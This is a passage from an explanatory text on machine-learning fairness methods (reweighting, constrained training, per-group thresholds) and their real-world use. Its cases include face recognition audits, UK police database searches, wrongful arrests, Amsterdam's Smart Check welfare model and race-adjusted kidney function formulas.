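A developer who can't collect better data or correct the labels can still use an algorithm to enforce a fairness criterion. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, sort these algorithms by the stage at which they intervene. Some change the training data, some change how the model learns, and some adjust the finished model's decisions. Researchers have proposed hundreds of these algorithms in about 15 years, according to Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*.

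### Reweighting the training data

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, wanted to train models on records of past discrimination, such as those of an employment agency whose clients had favoured white men for senior posts. Reweighting leaves every record as it is but gives some more influence than others. If group and label were unrelated, the share of examples with a given group and label would be the share in that group multiplied by the share with that label. Each example's weight is this expected share divided by the actual one:

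weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

In the hospital with 1,000 patients in each group, 35% of all patients have the disease. If group and disease were unrelated, sick members of group A would make up 0.5 × 0.35 = 17.5% of all patients. They actually make up 25%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.175/0.25 = 0.7.

| | Patients | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, sick | 500 | 0.7 | 350 |
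| Group A, healthy | 500 | 1.3 | 650 |
| Group B, sick | 200 | 1.75 | 350 |
| Group B, healthy | 800 | 0.8125 | 650 |

After weighting, 35% of each group is sick, and a mistake about a sick patient in group B counts two and a half times as much as one about a sick patient in group A. This pushes the model towards demographic parity, which makes sense for the employment agency because its labels reflect prejudice. But if the disease really is more common in group A, the weights will tend to make the model underestimate group A's risk and overestimate group B's.

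Kamiran and Calders tested several such methods on census records of 48,842 Americans. A decision tree trained on the original data predicted high incomes for men 16.5 percentage points more often than for women. With the sex column deleted, the gap was 16.7 points. A method similar to reweighting, which duplicates or removes borderline examples instead of weighting them, cut the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. Another method swaps labels. In an example with ten job applicants, employers had accepted four of the five men and two of the five women. The method changes the most promising rejected woman to "accepted" and the least promising accepted man to "rejected", so that each sex has three acceptances. Both methods generally balanced small gaps and high accuracy better than plain reweighting, but Amsterdam later chose reweighting for a model that checked welfare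 applications.

### Training with a constraint

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) look for the most accurate model whose gap between groups stays within a chosen tolerance. Ordinary learning algorithms can't follow such an instruction directly, so the method turns it into a penalty. With a single requirement, about false positive rates, the quantity to minimize is:

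error rate + λ × (gap − tolerance)

Here λ is the weight on the part of the gap that exceeds the tolerance. The hospital's model is wrong for 420 of the 2,000 patients (21%) and has a gap of 22.5 percentage points. Suppose the tolerance is five points, and another model is wrong for 24% of patients but has a gap of five points. If λ is 0.1, the original model's total is 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.175 = 0.2275, which is lower than the other model's 0.24. If λ is 0.5, the original model's total rises to 0.2975, so the other model has the lower total and is preferred.

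The method finds the right penalty for each requirement by alternating between two steps. It trains the best model under the current penalties, then raises the penalty for any requirement that the models so far have violated. A higher penalty changes how much each possible mistake in the training data counts. In the hospital, wrongly flagging a healthy patient would count more in group A and less in group B. Any learning algorithm that accepts such weights can do the retraining.

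The method stops when further changes in either the model or the penalties would make little difference. It keeps a mixture of the models trained along the way and picks one at random for each new patient, so two patients with identical records can get different decisions. The method can enforce demographic parity or equalized odds, but not predictive parity or calibration. It needs each patient's group during training but not afterwards, which helps if the hospital doesn't normally record it.

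### Setting a threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues change only the decision thresholds, not the model. For equal opportunity, one threshold per group is enough, because lowering a group's threshold raises its true positive rate until the groups match. Equalized odds requires both the true positive and false positive rates to match across groups, and one threshold per group may not achieve this. Choosing at random between two thresholds for the same group makes more combinations of the two rates possible.

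In the hospital, the true positive rates already match, but the false positive rates are 30% in group A and 7.5% in group B. The hospital's scores for group A aren't good enough to match group B's results, so satisfying equalized odds means making group B's results worse. The hospital could cancel 11% of group B's flags at random and send a random 25% of its unflagged patients for biopsies. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%. If a missed illness and an unnecessary biopsy count equally, this is the best way to satisfy equalized odds with these scores, but it raises the number of mistakes from 420 to 600.

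Adjusting thresholds is quick, needs no retraining and works with any model that produces scores. Its main practical drawback is that the system needs each person's group as an input when it makes a decision. Hardt and colleagues themselves recommend it only when a developer can no longer invest in better features and more data.

### Which method works best

Friedler and colleagues compared four fairness algorithms, some in several versions, on five datasets. They randomly split each dataset into training and test data ten times. No algorithm was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and the fairness of a single algorithm varied a surprising amount from one split to another. The smallest dataset covered 118 firefighters, so each test used only about 39 people. Even on census data covering more than 30,000 people, results varied widely for the algorithm that seemed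 to best balance accuracy and fairness to women. Many teams had tested their algorithms on only one split, so they could have mistaken luck for an improvement.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identified two other faults in earlier comparisons that made threshold adjustment look worse than it was. Researchers usually set thresholds to remove a gap completely, while the rival methods left some of it and so could preserve accuracy more easily. The rival methods also often started from better models.

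To correct the first fault, Cruz and Hardt developed a form of threshold adjustment that allows a gap of any chosen size. To correct the second, they reset the thresholds of each model trained with a fairness method to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. They call this "unprocessing", and it shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models in 11 test scenarios drawn from six datasets. Each scenario included 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods, among them Agarwal and colleagues' constrained training. They then chose the model with the most accurate scores, without regard to fairness, and adjusted its thresholds. At every size of gap between groups' error rates, this model matched or beat the accuracy of all the others, within the margin of statistical error. Hardt and colleagues had already proved that if a model's scores are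 close to the best possible, adjusting its thresholds gives decisions close to the best that equalized odds allows.

The other methods can still be useful. In three of the five main datasets, the model with the most accurate scores was produced using a fairness method. One possible reason is that constrained training used about ten times as much computing time as ordinary training. The study covered only equalized odds and tabular data, not images or text, and it did not include reweighting.

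In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven fairness methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attributes. They trained each method and an ordinary model for comparison five times on each combination, for a total of 5,440 models. No method consistently performed best, and the ranking changed from one dataset to the next. Many interventions changed a score by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

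These results challenge Cruz and Hardt less than they appear to, because Simson and colleagues adjusted the output of simple logistic regression models, whereas Cruz and Hardt's approach depends on starting with the most accurate model available. It is also unclear which threshold method the newer study used, since Hardt and colleagues' version is named in the text and a different one in a table. For tabular data and equalized odds, building the most accurate model possible and then adjusting its thresholds still seems the best default. A developer who has to keep a weaker model has more reason to try several methods, and should repeat the test on many random splits of the data.

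Poor documentation makes it harder to choose a method. Defrance and colleagues looked up 20 methods in popular software packages and, for 13 of them, could not find a clear statement of whether the method handled more than a two-group comparison. The documentation for one package's version of reweighting didn't state which definition of fairness it was meant to meet. There is also little evidence that these methods are used outside universities. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, reviewed 95 studies and found limited collaboration with industry and few solutions that were nearly ready for industry use.

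### The datasets behind the comparisons

Much of this research relies on three old datasets. Adult, which Chen and colleagues used, contains census data from 1994. Models use it to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, which corresponds to no obvious real decision. German Credit contains 1,000 records from 1973 to 1975. ProPublica's COMPAS data record arrests instead of crimes and contain the follow-up error that Barenstein found. Cruz and Hardt left COMPAS out, partly because some of its features reveal the outcome that a model is supposed to predict.

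They also rejected German Credit, because its coding makes it impossible to recover a person's sex accurately. Friedler and colleagues had assumed they could work out each borrower's sex and used the dataset to compare how fairly algorithms treated men and women, so that part of their comparison is unreliable. Two of their other four datasets were versions of the COMPAS data.

Simson and colleagues built FairGround, a larger collection of 44 datasets, to reduce this dependence. Its software downloads, prepares and divides the datasets in a standard way, so that different teams can run the same test. The choice of data affects which methods do best. On the three traditional datasets, three of the seven fairness methods never came first on either equalized odds or demographic parity. Across the whole collection, every method came first on equalized odds at least once. Some of that difference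 is expected, because a method tested on more datasets has more chances to come first.

FairGround is less varied than a reader might expect from a collection of 44 datasets. It counts different versions of a dataset separately, and the 44 come from about 22 sources. Ten are versions of data from a single US census survey, four are versions of German Credit and three are artificial. Nearly 60% of the datasets are from the United States. Standard preparation also can't repair bad labels, such as the arrests used as labels in the COMPAS data.

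The collection may be more useful for learning when a method works than for choosing the best method overall. Simson and colleagues trained additional models to predict each method's results from the properties of a dataset. For all seven methods, one important property was how easily the protected attribute could be inferred from the other features. This fits Ceccon and colleagues' finding that strong proxies can make false labels more damaging to one group.

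### Moving a model to a new hospital

Like most of the experiments on training data, these comparisons tested models on examples from the same source as the training data. In practice, a hospital may buy a model that a vendor trained on patients elsewhere.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with six collections of chest X-rays from around the world, and with skin and eye images. They found that models used signs of patients' demographics as shortcuts when diagnosing disease. Algorithms that corrected for these shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups while preserving accuracy, but only on data from the original source. In new settings, the models that had best balanced fairness and accuracy often lost that advantage.

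A threshold adjustment that equalizes detection rates at one hospital can fail to do so at another. Suppose the first hospital lowers group B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 so that the model finds 70% of the sick patients in each group. A second hospital uses the same model and thresholds, but its older scanners produce blurrier images, which lower the scores of sick patients in group B by 0.1. The 0.4 threshold therefore misses many more of them.

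Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that models whose internal calculations contained less demographic information were often the fairest in new settings. This helps in choosing between models but doesn't guarantee fairness at any particular hospital, which would still need to measure error rates by group among its own patients.

### Levelling down

In the hospital, levelling down harmed group B without helping group A. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that fairness methods for image recognition often made results worse for every group, including the most disadvantaged. Gaps narrowed because the group that the model had served best lost the most.

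One likely cause is that a large neural network can learn to classify almost every training example correctly. A constraint then has little to correct during training, because the gap between groups appears only on new images. Of the methods that Zietlow and colleagues tested, only their own improved results for disadvantaged groups. It generates additional training examples and adapts them to the groups that need help.

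Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that researchers have adopted strict equality by default, without justifying the harm it can do. For example, if a system misses more cancers in one group, making it miss more in the other would equalise the groups but help no one. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that this "levelling down" might sometimes be defensible, but find that researchers rarely measure or report what they would need to defend it. Russell also worked on the image-recognition study.

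Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds gives a company a reason to improve its predictions, which is one possible defence of the criterion. This is plausible for a lender, which loses profit until its predictions improve. It is much less convincing for a hospital, because poor predictions harm patients, who can't improve the model.

The objection also has less force when a system distributes something scarce. If a health programme has 100 places, a place that one patient loses goes to another, so someone benefits. In diagnosis and face recognition, by contrast, an accurate result for one person doesn't usually take anything away from anyone else.

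A third reply is to accept approximate equality. Cruz and Hardt point out that strict equalized odds can hold every group but one below its best accuracy, partly by making some decisions random. Even a small tolerance may let each group reach about its best accuracy, but it doesn't help much when the original gap is large. If the hospital allowed a difference of five percentage points and left group A's results unchanged, it would still have to raise group B's false positive rate from 7.5% to 25%.

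Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with minimum standards for every group. The hospital could, for example, require the model to find at least 80% of the sick patients in each group. With its present scores, the model would have to flag about 167 more patients in group A and 267 more in group B. This would find 70 more people with the disease but lead to roughly 360 more unnecessary biopsies. That may be worthwhile if the disease is deadly and the biopsy is safe. To find those 70 people without so many extra biopsies, the hospital would need more accurate scores.

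## Face recognition after the audits

People often confuse two uses of face-analysis software, gender classification and face recognition. The products in the Gender Shades audit classified faces as male or female. Face recognition verifies a person's identity by comparing two photographs, as at a passport gate, or identifies a stranger by comparing one photograph with a database of millions. A product could classify every woman's gender correctly and still mistake one woman for another, so progress on one task is poor evidence of progress on the other. Researchers have tested both tasks more than once, so their results can show whether the gaps between groups have closed.

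### The companies that Gender Shades named

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in August 2018, using the same photographs of parliamentarians. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's rate had been 20.8%, so it was now about 3% at most.

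The researchers also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of the darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%. Their overall error rates were 8.66% and 6.60%, well above those of the three companies from the first audit.

(The paper's abstract writes the reductions as percentages, without saying whether they are percentage points. They must be. It gives the fall in overall error as 5.72% to 8.3%, and if IBM's original 12.1% had fallen by only 8.3% of itself, IBM would still have been behind both Amazon and Kairos.)

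The comparison suggests that public criticism pushed the named companies to improve. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so they may also have been improving, from a worse starting point. Two companies are also a small comparison group. IBM already had a new model when the first results came out.

Another reason for caution is that the benchmark photographs were public. A company could have trained on them, or tested several versions of its product on them and released whichever scored best. Its error rate would then have fallen more on those photographs than on photographs of other people. There is no sign that any company did this, but a retest on the same photographs can't rule it out.

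The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) attributes Microsoft's improvement to balancing its datasets. That explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the training data.

### Government tests of identity matching

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition on images it keeps private, which makes it much harder for companies to tailor their software to the test. It has measured differences between demographic groups in hundreds of products since 2019.

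Overall accuracy has improved greatly. To test verification, NIST sets each product's threshold so that about one in 33,000 comparisons of different people produces a false match. It then counts how often the product fails to match two pictures of the same person. Between 2020 and 2025, this miss rate fell by two-thirds. The best product in January 2025 missed about one match in 800. Errors in searches of a large collection of police mugshots fell by four-fifths.

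To compare groups, NIST pairs photographs of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth, its rough proxy for race. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that each product has a single threshold for everyone. In the March 2025 results, the ten best products had a false positive rate about 23 times higher, on average, for people born in West Africa than for people born in Eastern Europe. The rate was 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. These differences compound, so the top product wrongly matched about one pair in 50 among West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

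In June 2026, Grother presented NIST's results for another product (*Face Recognition*, 2026). Among men aged 20 to 35, the product wrongly matched about one pair in 24,000 from Eastern Europe and one in 1,550 from West Africa.

NIST's 2019 study found that rates of false positives (false matches) often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while rates of false negatives (misses) usually differed by a factor of less than three. Misses depend heavily on the quality of the photograph, so poor lighting of dark skin can cause more of them. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, when the software gives strangers in one group higher similarity scores than strangers in another. Under-representation in the training data can cause this. In an extreme case, software trained on pictures of only one Black person might treat dark skin as a sign of that person's identity,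 and would then confuse other Black people with one another.

### Absolute and relative gaps

Whether these figures show progress depends on how one measures the gap. The absolute gap is one group's error rate minus the other's, and the relative gap is one rate divided by the other. In an invented example, a newer system makes fewer errors on both groups, and police use it more often.

| | Older system | Newer system |
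|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, group A | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| False positive rate, group B | 1.00% | 0.20% |
| Absolute gap | 0.90 points | 0.19 points |
| Relative gap | 10 times | 20 times |
| Searches for people in each group | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| False positives, group A | 10 | 10 |
| False positives, group B | 100 | 200 |

The absolute gap has shrunk, but the relative gap has doubled. Any one search is now less likely to produce a false positive for group B, yet there are twice as many false positives in total. The Federation of American Scientists warns that greater accuracy can lead to more errors by encouraging wider use.

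A tiny absolute gap can also become a large one when software searches a database. If the false positive rate for a single comparison is p, and the database contains N people from the same group as the person in the picture, the chance of at least one false match is roughly:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose N is 100,000. If p is one in a million, the chance is about 10%. If p is 23 times higher, it is about 90%. The gap between the groups is 0.0022 percentage points for a single comparison but about 80 percentage points for a search. NIST cautions that some search software doesn't treat a search as a series of separate comparisons, and the formula does not apply to such software. Still, a relative gap that hardly matters to someone unlocking a phone can be serious in a police search.

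### Which companies narrowed the gap

The Federation of American Scientists used NIST's data to see whether the relative gaps had shrunk over time. The 20 best products came from 12 companies, eight of which had submitted at least four versions. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had narrowed the gaps between regions of birth, sexes and age groups. All three of SenseTime's gaps had widened, and the other four companies had mixed results. The analysis correlated each gap with time, which shows the direction and steadiness of the change but not its size. Some of the trends may be due to chance, since a company could have submitted as few as four versions.

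The results suggest that companies can reduce the gap, but they do not show how the companies did so. There is some evidence that training data matter. A 2011 study found that Western software was better at recognizing white faces and East Asian software was better at recognizing East Asian ones. However, as with images of skin lesions, balanced datasets have not always produced equal accuracy. The pictures in a balanced dataset may also not be comparable across groups. One dataset with equal numbers of images from four racial groups consistently showed Asian and Indian faces larger than the others.

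Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, disputes the size of NIST's ratios and told the Federation that the company finds a difference of about 1.5 times between racial groups in practice. NIST's figures could be too high if cameras and lighting differ between countries. They could also be too high if some countries more often file one person's photographs under two names, because a correct match then counts as a false one. But Klare gave the 1.5 figure privately, without published data to support it, and also said that NIST's tests had helped the company find and reduce these differences. A British test, in which volunteers from every ethnic group posed for the same cameras, found a gap much larger than 1.5 times, although in older software.

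### The UK police database

British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million pictures of people in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. An officer submits a picture, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and the software lists similar faces. A false positive therefore endangers someone in the database, not the person in the submitted picture. The software dates from 2020, and its maker, Cognitec, has since updated it several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

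The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this version with pictures of 401 volunteers, most of them from acting agencies. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, split equally between men and women of three ethnic groups. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in another 3,914, where any match above the threshold was a false positive.

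| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people, though the exact ratio is unreliable because the white rate is so close to zero. At 0.70, the loosest setting, the ratio was only about four, which by itself would make that setting look the fairest, but the absolute gap had grown from 5.5 percentage points to 39.

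The software produced no false positives at the strictest setting, 0.90, but it found 98% of the Asian volunteers in the database, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

The laboratory also estimated who would be wrongly listed as the top match if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the wrong top matches, although they make up about 1% of arrests across the three ethnic groups. The real figure could differ, because the police database does not contain equal numbers from each group.

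Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police leaders had known about the bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by ordering a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

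The fall from 56% to 14% does not measure how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by only seven percentage points. The police probably lost more than that, because their pictures are often much worse than the volunteers' photographs, but some of the missing matches would have identified the wrong people. To judge the loss, the council would have needed to know how many of the lost leads were correct.

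The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use, but the Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, thresholds of 0.85 and above had lower success rates than this, so the police setting is probably 0.80 or lower.

In December 2025 the Home Office announced that it had bought a replacement, which police could use "at settings with no significant demographic variation". Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* identifies the supplier as Idemia, one of the companies that had narrowed its gaps in NIST's tests. In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights noted in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) that police outside a planned pilot still seemed to be using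 the old software, and asked whether they would have to keep the new software at its unbiased settings.

The committee was right to ask, because the laboratory also found no statistically significant difference in false positives between Black and white people when the old software was set to a threshold of 0.85. Better software could still be biased at the threshold police choose.

In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). It is unclear whether the replacement had entered general use by then. The same month, the government promised a new law and an independent oversight body (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026).

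### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that began with a false match. Most of those arrested were Black.

Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault on a security guard. Face recognition software had suggested him from a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and police then steered the guard towards identifying him. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Police also accused Robert Williams of stealing from a shop. There were no witnesses, so they showed the shop's video to an employee of its insurance company, who picked Williams from a set of photographs. Police did not check his alibi.

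In all three cases the software made the first mistake, but police had, or could easily have found, evidence that should have stopped the arrest. Such checks are essential because, as Grother explains, investigators often have the software return a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, and only the people reviewing the list can prevent a false positive.

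Human reviewers are not very good at checking the software's matches. The best software is now more accurate than a typical person at comparing strangers' faces, and it tends to fail on pictures that people also find difficult. People are also worse at recognizing faces of races other than their own. A witness's identification adds less evidence than it might seem, because the software chose the candidate for looking like the culprit. In New York, a victim picked Trevis Williams from a photo line-up although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described.

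The New York case suggests that requiring extra confirmation of each match would not easily solve the problem, though one commentator quoted by the Federation thinks it would be "stunningly easy" to solve it this way. The city's police already had a rule that a match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. British police have a similar rule, but the inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know about it. By November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. The parliamentary committee later received allegations that face recognition errors had led police to arrest men from ethnic minorities, including an Asian man accused of a burglary 100 miles away.

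Better training data might have prevented some of these false matches, but it can't restore detail that a picture never captured. The product that was best at matching mugshots missed about one match in 500 with mugshots, but about one in 30 when researchers gave it pictures from a kiosk. Surveillance pictures are often worse than kiosk pictures. Police investigating bank fraud in North Dakota had a white grandmother from Tennessee jailed for nearly six months, although she had never been to North Dakota, so belonging to a group that the software generally recognizes well is not enough protection.

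Where an organization uses the software also matters. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to look for shoplifters, mainly in areas with disproportionately non-white populations. Even software that was equally accurate for all racial groups would have produced more false accusations there. Rite Aid's database contained poor photographs, and the company did not teach staff that matches could be wrong. Staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. US regulators later banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

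Nobody knows whether wrongful arrests are becoming more or less common relative to the number of searches. The nine known cases are a minimum, and New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests using face recognition in five years. The high proportion of Black people among the known victims is consistent with the higher false positive rates in NIST's tests. But it could also arise if police search for Black suspects more often, or if Black people are over-represented in mugshot databases, which increases the chance of finding a lookalike. More balanced training data would address only the difference in error rates. Detroit has instead required its police to find other evidence against a person the software identifies before putting that person in a line-up.

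## Fairness measures in working systems: welfare, kidney care and advertising

Face recognition companies rarely explain what they changed between versions, so outsiders can measure the gaps between groups but often can't say why those gaps changed. In three other systems, the organization in charge announced a specific correction. Amsterdam reweighted the training data of a model that checked welfare applications. The US transplant network banned formulas that adjusted for race and gave patients back the waiting time they had lost. Meta changed how Facebook chooses who sees housing adverts. Only the transplant network had good data on whether the people affected by its correction benefited.

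### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers check welfare applications for irregularities and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworkers' screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, and avoid another scandal like the one over childcare benefits, in which the national government falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of fraud.

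The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that analysed the model, found that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The label depended on the judgement of city staff, and the city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. If staff had been too quick to suspect foreigners, the model could learn the same bias.

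The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council still wanted the city to abandon the project, arguing that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

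Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56, but a flag did not lead to automatic rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry on the model in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated and a third made the decision.

### The city's choice of criterion

The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of each group. It calculated this share out of everyone in the group, whereas the false positive rate counts only people whose applications were in order. It reasoned that needless investigations harm applicants, so no group should bear more than its share of them. It rejected making flags equally reliable for each group because it thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

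Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

On the city's own criterion, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among people whose applications were in order, they were 70% more likely. A critic could use the false positive rates to argue that the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, while a defender could reply that flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often.

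The city's criterion gives a smaller disparity because the base rates differ. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation, which left fewer non-Dutch people whom the model could wrongly flag. The criterion can therefore understate the risk to a non-Dutch applicant who has done nothing wrong. Its practical advantage is that the city only has to check the applications the model flags. To calculate a false positive rate, the city would also have to investigate some of the others.

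### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organizations do before replacing them with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

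To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not. The model then wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. However, the two groups now differed more in the share of flags that were wrong, and a gap between full-time parents and other applicants also grew.

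In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the reweighted model in a live pilot lasting a few months. This time, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot that November. Paul de Koning, who had managed it, said the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". He wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

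openresearch.amsterdam, a city research website, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was "inconclusive". One reason for the disagreement may be the lack of a clear comparison. Lighthouse Reports says the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, although the Pulitzer Center article describes people reviewing the same applications.

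### Why the bias reversed

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. Because more than half the training cases had deserved investigation, the model probably overestimated the risk posed by ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced wrongful flags, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but it can't easily explain the reversal between men and women. The city had not corrected for sex, and the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often on the earlier applications. Something else must have changed between the test and the pilot, such as the mix of applicants or the way staff judged them.

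Chance is another possibility. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% difference would then mean about 98 women, and a gap at least that large would arise by luck about 15% of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, luck would produce such a gap only about 4% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

Staff also decided which flags were wrong. If they were quicker to find problems in applications from non-Dutch men, then flags on Dutch women would more often count as mistakes, whether a caseworker or a model had raised them. That would fit the results of both the pilot and the test of the caseworkers, but not those of the first model, which staff had also judged. With so many possible causes and so few applications, "inconclusive" seems a fair description of the evidence on bias, and that was a good reason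 not to expand the system.

### Whether correcting one measure must worsen another

In the hospital example, better data narrowed three gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports is wrong to claim that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". The impossibility theorems do not imply this either.

Three of the measures in the table can even be equal at the same time, because one is the product of the other two:

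share of the group wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

For non-Dutch applicants, the calculation is 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%. A model that flags both groups at the same rate, with equally reliable flags, must also meet the city's criterion.

Given the base rates above, a hypothetical model that flagged 420 of every 1,000 people in each group, 140 of them wrongly, would have a false positive rate of about 35% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. That gap of about eight percentage points is less than half the first model's 18, so all four gaps would have shrunk at once. The model would have to judge Dutch applicants better than the first one did, which the city's data may not have allowed. Amsterdam's reweighting narrowed one gap and widened another, but this resulted from using one method on one dataset and was not mathematically necessary.

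### What replaced the model

Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said stopping it was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times.

Hans de Zwart, who had advised the city to end the project, objected to profiling applicants at all. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. This idea resembles Green's proposal to offer people with high scores support instead of punishment.

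### Correcting waiting times for kidney transplants

Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The result is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a lower number means worse kidney function. For years, some formulas included a term that raised the result for Black patients by roughly 16% to 18%, according to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*.

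This could delay a transplant. In the United States, patients who are not on dialysis can start building up waiting time once their eGFR is 20 or lower. Suppose a patient has an eGFR of 18 without the race term. A 16% increase would raise it to 20.9. A Black patient would have to wait for further kidney damage before qualifying, while a white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result would qualify immediately.

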